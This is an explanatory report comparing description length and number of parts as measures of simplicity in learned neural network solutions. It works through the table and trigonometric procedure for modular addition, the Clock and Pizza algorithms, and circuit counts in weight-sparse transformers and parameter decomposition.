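# Description length and number of parts as measures of simplicity in what neural networks learn

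## What is being called simple

A neural network can often fit the same data in several ways, and researchers who compare these solutions tend to call some simpler than others. They usually mean that a solution takes fewer bits to describe or has fewer interacting parts. People seldom say which they mean, because a solution that is simpler by one measure is often simpler by the other. But the two measures can rank solutions differently, and neither is easy to calculate for a trained network.

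A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes an input, such as an image or a pair of numbers, through layers of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps to produce an output. Training usually starts from random weights. An algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs on a set of examples (the training data) with the right answers, summarises the error as a single number (the training loss), and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Researchers test the network on examples kept out of training (held-out data) to see whether it generalises, that is, whether what it learned carries over to new inputs.

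We can't tell from a low training loss how the network gets its answers. A person, for example, can multiply by looking up the product or by working it out. A printed multiplication table for the numbers 1 to 12 holds 144 products, and a reader finds 7 × 8 at row 7, column 8. This is a lookup table, a solution that stores a separate answer for each input. Long multiplication is a procedure, a solution that computes the answer by steps shared across inputs. To find 47 × 36, a person multiplies digit by digit, carries, shifts and adds to get 1,692.

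A multiplication table for all pairs from 0 to 999 needs a million entries, and each further digit multiplies that by a hundred, while the instructions for long multiplication stay the same. Those instructions also work for products missing from a small table, such as 13 × 13. A misprint in the table affects one product, but a pupil who has learned the wrong rule for carrying will get many products wrong. Long multiplication still relies on a memorised table of single-digit products, so the contrast is not absolute.

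### Weights, effective program and function

The word "simple" can describe a network's weights, the input-output function that the network computes, or the mechanism by which these particular weights compute that function. In this report, "effective program" refers to that mechanism.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes two ways to change a network's weights without changing the function it computes. One is to reorder the neurons (the units that make up a layer) along with their connections. Ten neurons can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, all with the same outputs. The other works for a common type of neuron that passes on positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. It multiplies everything coming into the neuron by a positive number and divides everything going out by the same number. If such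 a neuron has one incoming weight of 1 and one outgoing weight of 1, the sum of the squared weights, a common measure of their size, is 2. Changing the weights to 10 and 0.1 raises the sum to 100.01, but the output stays the same for every input.

Different effective programs can also compute the same function. For example, a complete table of products up to 999 × 999 gives the same answers in that range as long multiplication. The differences can be subtler in trained networks. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examines networks that learned modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, so that 8 + 6 gives 2 when the fixed number is 12. Similarly built networks used different algorithms, which the paper calls Clock and Pizza, and which one was more common changed sharply with the width of the network and the strength of one of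 its components. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later argued that both algorithms, though different in their details, carry out the same more abstract algorithm. Whether two networks run "the same program" therefore depends on how detailed the description of the program is.

Once training is over, only the function matters, because two networks with the same function give the same answers to new inputs. But the mechanism a network builds during training affects which function it ends up with. The training data cover only some of the inputs, and what the network does with the rest depends on the mechanism it has built to handle the ones it saw. Training also changes the function only by changing the weights, so two networks that compute the same function now can compute different ones after further training. In the example above,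 a small step of ordinary gradient descent changes the neuron's output for an input of 1 about fifty times as much in the second version as in the first.

### Bits and parts

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify something in a stated code or language. A part is a unit of a learned algorithm that does one job and interacts with few other units. People informally call this a moving part.

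A telephone directory has few parts and a long description. Using it takes one operation, looking up a name, but no rule connects names with numbers, so a full description has to include every digit. A loop can have a short description and many parts. The instruction "start from 1 and double it a thousand times" fits on one line but takes a thousand steps to run. A computer can use the same circuitry for every step. A standard feed-forward network runs each layer only once per input, so if it carries out the steps one by one, it must do so in successive layers. The network's description can still be short, because it can say "the same layer, repeated", but a count of its working units would come to a thousand.

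Even people who agree to measure simplicity by description length may be describing different things. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that discussions of simplicity are often "problematically vague" and separates two notions. "Re-writing simplicity", which he takes from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, is the length of the code needed to write the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. "Parameter simplicity" is roughly the number of weights that the network devotes to the algorithm. Carlsmith prefers parameter simplicity for his own purposes because it avoids an arbitrary choice of programming language and concerns a resource that training has to allocate, though he leaves open how to measure it.

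He also warns against using "simpler" to mean only "more probable beforehand". The claim that simple solutions are more likely would then be true by definition and uninformative.

Counting all the weights in a network doesn't measure the simplicity of what it has learned. A network with 400,000 weights at 32 bits each takes up 12.8 million bits whether it has learned a simple procedure, a set of stored answers or nothing. A useful measure has to reflect how much of that capacity the solution needs.

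### Kolmogorov complexity and minimum description length

The most general version of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, written K. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal machine, meaning a machine that can run any program:

K(s) = the smallest length of any program p that prints s.

In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, and a one-line loop of about forty characters prints it, which is about 350 bits at eight bits a character. The second records tosses of a fair coin. The shortest program that prints it almost certainly contains the whole sequence, because there are far fewer short programs than sequences. Fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a description more than ten bits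 shorter than itself. The third sequence has about four times as many 0s as 1s but is otherwise random, and a good code can use the imbalance to shorten it to roughly 7,200 bits.

The value of K depends on the programming language, but for any two general-purpose languages, the shortest programs for the same data differ in length by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. This constant hardly matters for a long sequence, but Grünwald points out that it can decide the result for a small data set. Carlsmith is unsure when one may ignore it in arguments about what training favours. A worse problem is that no algorithm can find the shortest program in every case.

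The definition extends from sequences to functions, where K is the length of the shortest program that computes the function. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the length of a program is easy to measure, but it is much less clear how to measure the complexity of what a network computes in a comparable way. K also refers to the shortest program anyone could write, so a network that computes a simple function with an enormous table has a long effective program even though the function has low K.

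The minimum description length principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, turns the same idea into a rule for choosing between models. It recommends the model that minimises

bits for the model + bits for the data given the model.

Shaw and colleagues, and Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, explain the sum with a sender and a receiver. Alice wants to send Bob the answers to a list of questions that they both already have. She first sends a model, then whatever else Bob needs to recover the answers exactly. If the model gives the right answer a probability of p, sending that answer takes −log₂ p bits, which is zero if the model is certain of it, one if p is 1/2, and seven if p is 1/128. For a network that outputs probabilities, the total number of these bits over the training data is the usual training loss, so ordinary training without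 further penalties minimises only the second term. As Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) explain in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, minimising the first term alone gives a model that fits the data poorly, while minimising the second alone gives one that overfits, which means that it learns the accidents of the training data along with the pattern.

An invented example shows how the sum applies to tables. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, and each has one of 128 possible answers, so sending one answer in full takes seven bits. The totals below leave out the few bits needed to tell Bob what sort of message to expect.

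| What Alice sends | Bits for the model | Bits for the data given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer in full, no model | 0 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| A table of all the answers | 7,000 | 0 | 7,000 |
| A table of half the answers, then the rest | 3,500 | 3,500 | 7,000 |
| A 300-bit procedure that is always right | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| A 300-bit procedure that is wrong 50 times, then corrections | 300 | about 850 | about 1,150 |

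If the answers are random, the last two rows are almost certainly out of reach, and a lookup table only moves bits from one column to the other. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that a table that memorises the data removes all the remaining uncertainty but takes exactly as many bits to describe as it removes. Unlike a procedure, the table takes 7,000 bits even when the answers follow a rule. The last row combines a rule with a list of exceptions. Each exception takes about ten bits to identify the question and seven to give the answer, so a rule with a short list of exceptions can still be shorter than the full table.

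MDL is less definite than its formula suggests, because the number of bits needed to describe a model depends on the code. Grünwald notes that the same model can have a very long description under one code and a short one under another, so a careless choice of code makes the result arbitrary. Researchers also disagree about what the code should describe in a neural network. Yang and colleagues point out that some studies measure the compression of weights and others the compression of representations, the internal values that a network computes from its inputs.

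### Why simplicity might matter for new inputs

The practical interest in all this comes from the belief that simpler solutions generalise better. The intuition again rests on counting. Short programs are few, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if one of them matched a thousand answers without capturing something of the rule behind them. Long programs are so numerous that some of them will match any answers whatever. DeMoss and colleagues cite a bound that makes this exact. If n training examples come independently from one source, then with probability at least 1 − δ

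error on new inputs ≤ error on training data + √[(K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n],

where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the learned solution. With 1,000 examples, no training errors and δ set to 0.05, a 300-bit solution has an error rate of at most about 0.4. For a 7,000-bit table the bound comes to almost 1.9, which is no guarantee at all, as an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound runs in one direction only. A short description limits how badly a solution can do, but a long one does not prove that it will do badly.

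Chatterjee and Sudijono (2024), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, prove that if a program in a simple language generated the data (one of their examples is a test for prime numbers), then the network with the shortest description among those that fit the training data will, with high probability, generalise. The theorem is about this shortest network, which ordinary training does not explicitly search for.

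Grünwald defends the preference for simple models as a strategy for small samples, which can work well even when the process behind the data is very complicated. Yang and colleagues note that it is still debated whether such reasoning holds for networks with far more weights than training examples. It is also unclear whether description length is quite the right quantity. *Simple versus Short*, a note on the mathematical theory of Bayesian learning, argues that the theory favours more than short descriptions, and that in one setting it also favours solutions that correct errors as they run.

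### Grokking

Much of the experimental evidence comes from grokking, in which a network suddenly succeeds on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, reported this in small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, which they trained on tables of arithmetic operations with some entries missing. In their best-known run, the network was trained on half of the possible equations for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of the training equations right within 1,000 steps, barely generalised before step 100,000, and came close to perfect on the held-out equations only near step 1,000,000. Weight decay, a common technique that pulls weights towards zero during training, greatly reduced the amount of data the networks needed to generalise. On some operations the networks never generalised. For x³ +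 xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the training equations, even with 95% of the table to learn from. Power and colleagues remark that to such a model the data are "effectively random", although a short formula generated every entry. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same delay in linear regression and other statistical models. The small arithmetic tasks are especially useful because researchers know the rule in advance and, for modular addition, have been able to identify the trigonometric procedure that replaces the stored answers.

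## Modular addition as a table and as a procedure

We can roughly quantify both the table and the trigonometric procedure for modular addition. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines the best-known case, a small transformer that adds modulo 113, so that 70 + 60 gives 17. The bit counts below are our own calculations from the published set-ups, not figures from the papers.

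### The cost of a table

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. Each pair has one of 113 possible answers, which takes log₂ 113, or about 6.82 bits, to store, so the full table takes about 87,100 bits. Since a + b = b + a, a table can store one answer for both orders, which leaves 6,441 answers and about 43,900 bits. The smaller table also needs a short instruction to ignore the order, which is already a small piece of procedure.

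A network that only has to fit its training data can store less. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs, or about 3,831, and the answers for those pairs take about 26,100 bits. A table that also records which of the 12,769 pairs it contains needs about 11,250 more bits, or roughly 37,400 in total. A scheme that may return any answer for the missing pairs can avoid most of these extra bits.

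A table that ignores the order of the two numbers would also get some held-out pairs right, because for about 30% of them the training data contain the same two numbers in the other order. It would have to guess the rest, so partial success on held-out data doesn't show that a network has learned to add.

### Adding by angles

The procedure works like a clock face with 113 positions instead of 12. Neighbouring positions are about 3.19 degrees apart, so 70 is at 223.0 degrees and 60 is at 191.2 degrees. These angles add up to 414.2 degrees, which is one full turn plus 54.2 degrees, the position of 17. Removing the full turn is equivalent to subtracting 113 from 70 + 60 to get the remainder.

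A network has no built-in way to add angles. It can describe a point on the circle by two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, and then combine the coordinates of two points by multiplication. Nanda and colleagues describe the procedure in four steps, with w standing for 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency:

1. The embedding, which turns each input number into a list of values, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
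2. The middle layers multiply these values and combine the products: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output layers compare the result with every candidate answer c: cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the results. The candidate with the highest total score is its answer.

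For 70 and 60 at frequency 1, the first formula in step 2 gives about 0.72 − 0.13 = 0.59, which is the cosine of 54.2 degrees. The score in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer, because the remaining angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

One frequency would be enough if the network could compare scores with perfect precision, but some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, each step from one number to the next moves 14 places round the circle. Eight steps make 112 places, one short of a full turn, so an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. Nanda and colleagues point out that frequency 35 gives the same wrong answer −0.990, so adding the two waves puts its total well below the right answer's. Their main network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the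 right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 16 places away on either side, score about 2.59.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the saving in general terms. The same few waves are used to compute every cell of the addition table, so no cell needs its own entry. The book adds that a network need not carry out the formula literally. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular network does.

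### The evidence from the trained network

Nanda and colleagues' network reads the sequence "a b =" and gives its answer at the equals sign. It has an embedding, then an attention layer with four heads, which pass information from one position in the sequence to another, and then a layer of 512 neurons. The network soon got all its training pairs right but only succeeded on the held-out pairs after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

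The waves appear directly in the trained network's weights. The embedding of the 113 numbers has sizeable components at only six frequencies, and the later layers make substantial use of five. The map from the neurons to the output scores has about ten directions that matter, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Subtracting those ten leaves less than 0.55% of the map's overall size. The formulas in step 2 explain between 93% and 98% of the variation in the values that the neurons send along these directions.

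The network outputs 113 scores for each of 12,769 pairs, or more than 1.4 million numbers in total. A sum of five cosine waves, with one adjustable coefficient each, explains 95% of the variation in these scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with this sum, the loss on held-out pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the remaining 5% of the variation didn't help the network add.

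A good fit can still be a coincidence, so the researchers also ran ablations, removing or replacing a component's activity to see whether the behaviour depends on it. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Blocking the ten directions between the neurons and the output, with the others left in place, raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely. These tests are the strongest evidence that the network relies on the waves and doesn't merely contain them.

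The match is looser for individual neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explain more than 85% of the neuron's variation. Replacing those 433 neurons with the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and changed no answers. The test left the other 79 neurons unchanged, so it doesn't show what they do.

Nanda and colleagues then tracked progress through earlier stages of training with two measures, the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the scores and the training loss when those five are removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network fitted its training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, removing them raised the training loss more and more, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. The network's performance on held-out pairs suddenly improved only after that, as the remains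 of the memorised solution disappeared. Nanda and colleagues link this order of events to weight decay.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research that reverse-engineers networks, notes that such measures usually come from analysing the finished mechanism. Here a researcher has to find the five frequencies in the trained network before tracking them from the start of training. The measures also provide little information about how the network memorised. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the finished network, and the 26,100 bits above are the length of the training answers in a plain table, not a measurement of whatever the network was doing at pass 1,400.

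The result holds up well in similar networks. Four more runs with different random starting weights each used three or four frequencies, which differed from run to run. Across a wider range of settings, networks used between two and nine. The fit was poorer in some of these settings. In a network trained on 80% of the pairs, for example, two frequencies explained only 64% of the variation in the scores. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) looked for the same mechanism in an image generator that receives pictures of a and b and has to draw the answer. Its attention layer contained the separate sines and cosines, and the next layer contained their products.

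### The cost of the procedure

There are 56 different frequencies, because k and 113 − k produce the same cosine wave. Five can be chosen from 56 in 3,819,816 ways, so specifying the choice takes about 22 bits. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which studied a two-layer network, the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network ends up with. These 22 bits therefore reflect the starting weights and contain no information about addition.

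We also have to describe the method itself. In Python it looks like this:

```
C=lambda x:cos(2*pi*x/113)
S=lambda x:sin(2*pi*x/113)
max(range(113),key=lambda c:sum((C(k*a)*C(k*b)-S(k*a)*S(k*b))*C(k*c)+(S(k*a)*C(k*b)+C(k*a)*S(k*b))*S(k*c)for k in(14,35,41,42,52)))
```

This comes to about 185 characters, 16 of which list the frequencies. The others take about 1,350 bits at eight bits a character. The frequencies take another 22 bits, so the whole procedure takes about 1,370 bits, less than a sixtieth of the length of the full table.

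The trigonometric program's length of 1,350 bits depends heavily on what the language provides. Python has built-in support for sines and cosines. A language without them could store 113 values and get the others by symmetry, which adds about 900 bits at eight bits per value. Eight bits are precise enough because the correct answer scores far above the best wrong one. Python also has a remainder operation, so the nine characters `(a+b)%113` compute the same function in 72 bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of the function is therefore far below the length of the trigonometric program. A network has no remainder operation, so the trigonometric program might well be the shorter of the two in a language suited to networks.

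The network has no ready-made sine or cosine either. Its embedding is a lookup table that holds a separate set of values for each of the 113 numbers. For five frequencies it needs a sine and a cosine per number, or 1,130 values, which take about 9,000 bits at eight bits each. Describing them as waves takes only the 22 bits and the formula. Like long multiplication, the procedure contains a small table, but this one grows in proportion to the modulus, not its square.

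| What is described | Bits, approximately |
|---|---|
| All 12,769 answers | 87,100 |
| The 6,441 answers needed if order is ignored | 43,900 |
| The training answers and the pairs they belong to | 37,400 |
| The training answers alone | 26,100 |
| The trigonometric procedure in Python, with five frequencies | 1,370 |
| `(a+b)%113` in Python | 72 |
| All the network's weights at 32 bits each | 7,200,000 |

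The last row gives the size of the network itself. The embedding and output layers, the attention heads and the connections to and from the neurons have roughly 226,000 weights in total, leaving out a few hundred constants that the network adds during its computation. These weights take up 7.2 million bits regardless of what the network has learned, about eighty times as many as the full table.

The gap between table and procedure widens as the modulus grows. For addition modulo 1,009, the full table takes about 10.2 million bits. Even if the network used eight frequencies, choosing them would take only about 56 bits, and the program would be barely longer.

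Nanda and colleagues offer a similar comparison as a speculative explanation of grokking. The complexity of memorising grows with the training set, while that of the general solution stays the same, so beyond some size memorising is the more complex of the two. If complexity is measured by the length of a Python program, that size is small, because the general program's 1,370 bits could store only about 200 answers. But their networks didn't generalise within 40,000 passes when trained on 20% of the pairs, which is more than 2,500 examples. The length of a Python program therefore doesn't explain why training favours one solution over the other.

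Training also did not find the shortest version of the trigonometric procedure. A single frequency would take about 6 bits to name instead of 22 and would still give the right answer every time in exact arithmetic. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that networks can learn such solutions but rarely do, because the right answer scores only slightly higher than the wrong ones. The gap is about 0.0015 with one frequency, compared with 2.41 for the five frequencies above. To separate the answers equally well, the single wave would need to be about 1,500 times as tall as each of the five.

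### The number of parts

Each entry in a table does one job and doesn't interact with any other, so by the definition of a part the full table has 12,769 parts. Yet the telephone directory counted as having few parts, because using it takes only one operation. The number of parts depends on whether we count stored entries or only the operations performed on them. The trigonometric network raises the same difficulty.

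| What counts as one part | Full table | Trigonometric network |
|---|---|---|
| A kind of operation | 1 (look up) | 4 (make waves, multiply, compare, add up) |
| A unit that does its work separately | 12,769 entries | 5 frequencies |
| A physical component | 12,769 stored answers | 4 attention heads and 512 neurons |

The table is simpler if we count kinds of operation, but the procedure is simpler on either of the other counts. Counting five frequencies also makes them look more independent than they are. Most neurons handle a single frequency, and the connections from those neurons to the output keep the frequencies apart. But Nanda and colleagues found that only two of the four attention heads multiply waves, each at one frequency, while the other two strengthen all five frequencies at once.

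We can also count directions, the independent patterns through which a matrix of weights acts. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained a transformer of the same design on addition modulo 97 and deleted the weaker directions of each main weight matrix until the outputs changed by more than 10%. The matrices needed 27 to 53 directions before the network generalised and 8 to 13 afterwards. A wave of a single frequency takes up two directions, so the later count is about what four to six frequencies would need.

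### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* describes some networks that add by the procedure above, called Clock, and others that use a different algorithm, called Pizza. The paper's networks add modulo 59 and train on 80% of the 3,481 pairs. Some have normal attention, while others have fixed attention, which removes their most natural way to multiply one input by another.

Pizza also begins by placing the two numbers on a circle. It then takes the point halfway between them, which lies inside the circle. For all pairs with the same answer, these midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each answer therefore has its own pair of opposite slices, like slices of a pizza, and the network only has to find out which slices the midpoint is in. For this it needs absolute values, which two ordinary neurons can supply between them, and no multiplication of inputs. The score for a candidate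 answer becomes

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The first factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are on the circle, and the second is the Clock score. If the numbers lie on nearly opposite sides, their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet, and the product of the two factors is close to zero for every candidate.

This weakness makes it possible to tell the two apart. When the researchers kept only one circle in the embedding of a network with fixed attention, its accuracy dropped to zero for particular differences between a and b, as Pizza predicts. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. One circle gave 32.8% accuracy overall, and three gave 91.4%. So the circles in a Pizza network also make up for one another's errors, and anyone counting parts has to decide whether three copies of a procedure, each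 of which fails on some differences, are three parts or one.

The paper also analyzes the weights of one Pizza network. In the textbook version, four absolute values, or eight neurons, are enough for one circle. The real network used 44 neurons. Describing what they do along just one output direction takes 176 numbers, or roughly 2,000 bits at the three decimal places the paper prints. Together, the neurons closely approximate a simple cosine. The effective program is therefore short if we accept the cosine as a description, but much longer if we have to describe all 44 neurons.

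Many networks in the study fitted neither pattern well. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task, and around 10% of the deeper ones, passed the paper's strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or on a curve in three dimensions. The paper leaves their algorithms for later study, so nobody yet knows how many bits or parts those solutions need.

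### One algorithm or several

Two papers from 2025 by overlapping groups of researchers argue that the variety is mostly superficial. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* proposes that Clock and Pizza share an algorithm modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about finding a number from several remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a group of evenly spaced candidates, and only one candidate belongs to both groups.

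Because 113 is prime, it can't be split up this way. According to the paper, networks do something similar with approximate groups. On the circle for frequency 14, the numbers 0, 8, 16 and 24 are neighbours, and a neuron that responds to one also responds slightly more or less strongly to the others. The neuron narrows the answer to a region of that circle. Neurons at other frequencies do the same on circles where the numbers are in a different order, and only the right answer is in all the regions.

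The paper also estimates how many frequencies this algorithm needs. If the frequencies are random, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, the paper's formula shows that six frequencies are enough for a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every wrong one by at least a tenth of the maximum score. The number of frequencies counted in trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve.

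Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding are an exception, because they use every available frequency, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113. Adding an embedding or another layer reduces this to a handful, and the paper describes this reduction as unexplained. Our two measures rank these networks differently. Using every frequency saves the 22 bits needed to specify which 5 to use, but it raises the number of frequencies from 5 to 56.

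In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the Clock, as *The Clock and the Pizza* defines it, doesn't arise naturally. They downloaded one Clock and one Pizza network from the earlier study and looked at all the neurons for a given frequency together. In both networks, the values entering these neurons formed the same flat disc, with two directions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. Adding the two points on the circle, as Pizza does, produces this pattern. A true Clock would have produced the angle of the sum by this stage.

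The finding casts doubt on the claim that attention does the multiplying in the middle of the computation. It doesn't affect the claim that the output contains five cosine waves, or the ablations that support it. Part of the disagreement may arise because Nanda and colleagues fitted their formulas to the neurons' outputs, while the later papers examine their inputs. Which procedure the network uses makes little difference to the bit count, because a language with names for both needs one bit to specify which is meant.

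Researchers have had a similar dispute about tasks beyond addition. Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining two elements into a third. Rearranging a list twice in a row is another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* recounts that Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks solve all such tasks by a generalised version of adding angles. Stander and colleagues then analysed networks trained on rearrangements and found that they sort elements into exact groups instead. The 2025 paper suggests that approximate groups explain both cases and conjectures that networks will use them for every group operation. However, addition and rearrangement are at opposite ends of the range, and the paper didn't test anything in between.

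## Counting the parts of a learned algorithm

The table for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 parts if we count stored answers, but only one if we count kinds of operation. So we need a rule for what counts as a part.

### What may count as a part

One useful rule limits how many inputs a part can have. Without a limit, a single part could read both numbers in full and hold the whole addition table, so every solution could count as one part. Digital circuits avoid this because their parts are logic gates, which typically read two bits and output one. A table with four entries describes such a gate completely, while a part that reads 20 bits could need more than a million entries.

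The limit doesn't rule out any solution, because two-input gates can compute any function of a fixed number of bits. But it does turn a large table into many small parts, so counting parts comes close to counting bits. For example, a circuit that adds two seven-bit numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 when the sum exceeds 112 needs fewer than 100 gates. If the 12,769 answers were random, the circuit would almost certainly need more than 3,000, because the answers would contain 87,100 bits and each gate in a circuit of that size takes only about 27 bits to describe (4 for its table and 23 for the sources of its two inputs).

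Neurons break this rule because each neuron in a standard network reads all the values that the previous layer passes on, often hundreds of them. But a neuron can't implement an arbitrary lookup table, because it only adds up its inputs with fixed weights and applies one simple function to the total. For example, a neuron that turns negative sums into zero can't detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on.

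A neuron's inputs are also numbers with many digits, so a single input could in principle carry a lot of information. Limiting the number of inputs therefore does little to limit the information a neuron uses, unless the network distinguishes only a few values of each input.

### Finding and counting a circuit

Researchers usually count the parts behind one behaviour, not those of the whole network. They first choose the units, which may be neurons, attention heads, single connections or learned features (patterns of activity that stand for something, such as an open bracket). They then collect examples of the behaviour and set a tolerance for how much worse the network may do on them. They ablate units in search of the smallest set that keeps the network within the tolerance, and the size of that set is the count.

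*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, counts very small parts. A transformer keeps a running list of values for each token (a word or piece of a word), and every layer reads from this list and adds its results to it. Each entry in the list is called a residual channel. In this study, a node is any single neuron, any single channel inside an attention head, or any single read or write of a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. A neuron that reads one residual channel and writes to one therefore makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

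The behaviours are 20 small tasks in Python code, each with two possible next tokens. In one task, the network has to close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. The tolerance is an average loss of 0.15, roughly what a network gets by giving the right answer a probability of 86%. Giving each option a probability of 50% results in a loss of 0.69.

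Thousands of nodes have too many combinations to test, so Gao and colleagues give each node an adjustable number that switches it on or off. An algorithm trains these numbers to lower the sum of the task loss and a penalty for each node that stays on. An on–off switch has no slope that training can use, so the algorithm uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. A node that is off is fixed at its average value from the training data, for every token and every example. The researchers ran this search 256 times for each network and task, with different settings. Their main measure is the number of edges in the resulting circuits, averaged over the tasks.

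### Training networks to have small circuits

Ordinary networks tend to spread a concept over many neurons, which makes their circuits large. Gao and colleagues discouraged this by training transformers on Python code with a limit on the number of nonzero weights:

minimise the training loss, subject to at most k weights being nonzero.

After each step, the training algorithm sets all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The number of weights it keeps starts high and falls over the first half of training. In the sparsest networks only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few inputs, much like a logic gate.

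The researchers then compared a sparse network with an ordinary one that predicted Python code equally well. The sparse network's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

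A second circuit decides whether to close one bracket or two, and the researchers' minimal version has seven nodes and four edges. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. A long list lowers the average, so the researchers predicted that the network would close too few brackets. The full network made this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for the mechanism than the small number of nodes and edges is.

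Gao and colleagues also tested how precise the values in the circuits need to be by restricting every node to two values. This often worked, although the results were noisy. Some nodes clearly need more than two values. For example, one node in the bracket circuit distinguishes text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

Gao and colleagues note that specifying which k of a network's N weights are nonzero takes roughly k log N bits. Widening the network while keeping k fixed therefore lengthens the description, even though it leaves fewer connections per neuron. In their experiments, wider networks with the same k predicted code better and had smaller circuits.

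Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. The researchers also examined only three circuits in detail, and picked those because they looked simple. Their results show that a suitable constraint can produce small circuits, but don't show that ordinary training does.

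The researchers made a first attempt to connect sparse and ordinary networks by training a sparse network together with maps that translate between its values and those of an ordinary network. When they changed the sparse network's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary network became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse networks can be explained individually, unlike in ordinary networks.

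### Splitting weights into components

Another approach uses an algorithm to find the units in an ordinary trained network. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and writes it as the sum of several other lists, called components. A component can involve many neurons in several layers, and many components can share a neuron.

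The components have to add up to the original weights, and the network should need only a few of them to process any one input. Each component should also be simple, here meaning that its matrices have low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions through which it acts. A matrix of rank one responds to a single pattern of inputs and produces a single pattern of outputs.

Braun and colleagues derive this from minimum description length. For each input, they count the bits needed to list the components in use and how strongly each one contributes. With C components in total and α bits for each strength, this comes to

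bits for one input = sum, over the components in use, of (log₂ C + α × rank).

Suppose there are 1,024 rank-one components and each strength takes eight bits. Listing all the strengths takes 8,192 bits. If the input needs only five components, each one takes ten bits to name and eight bits for its strength, so describing all five takes 90 bits.

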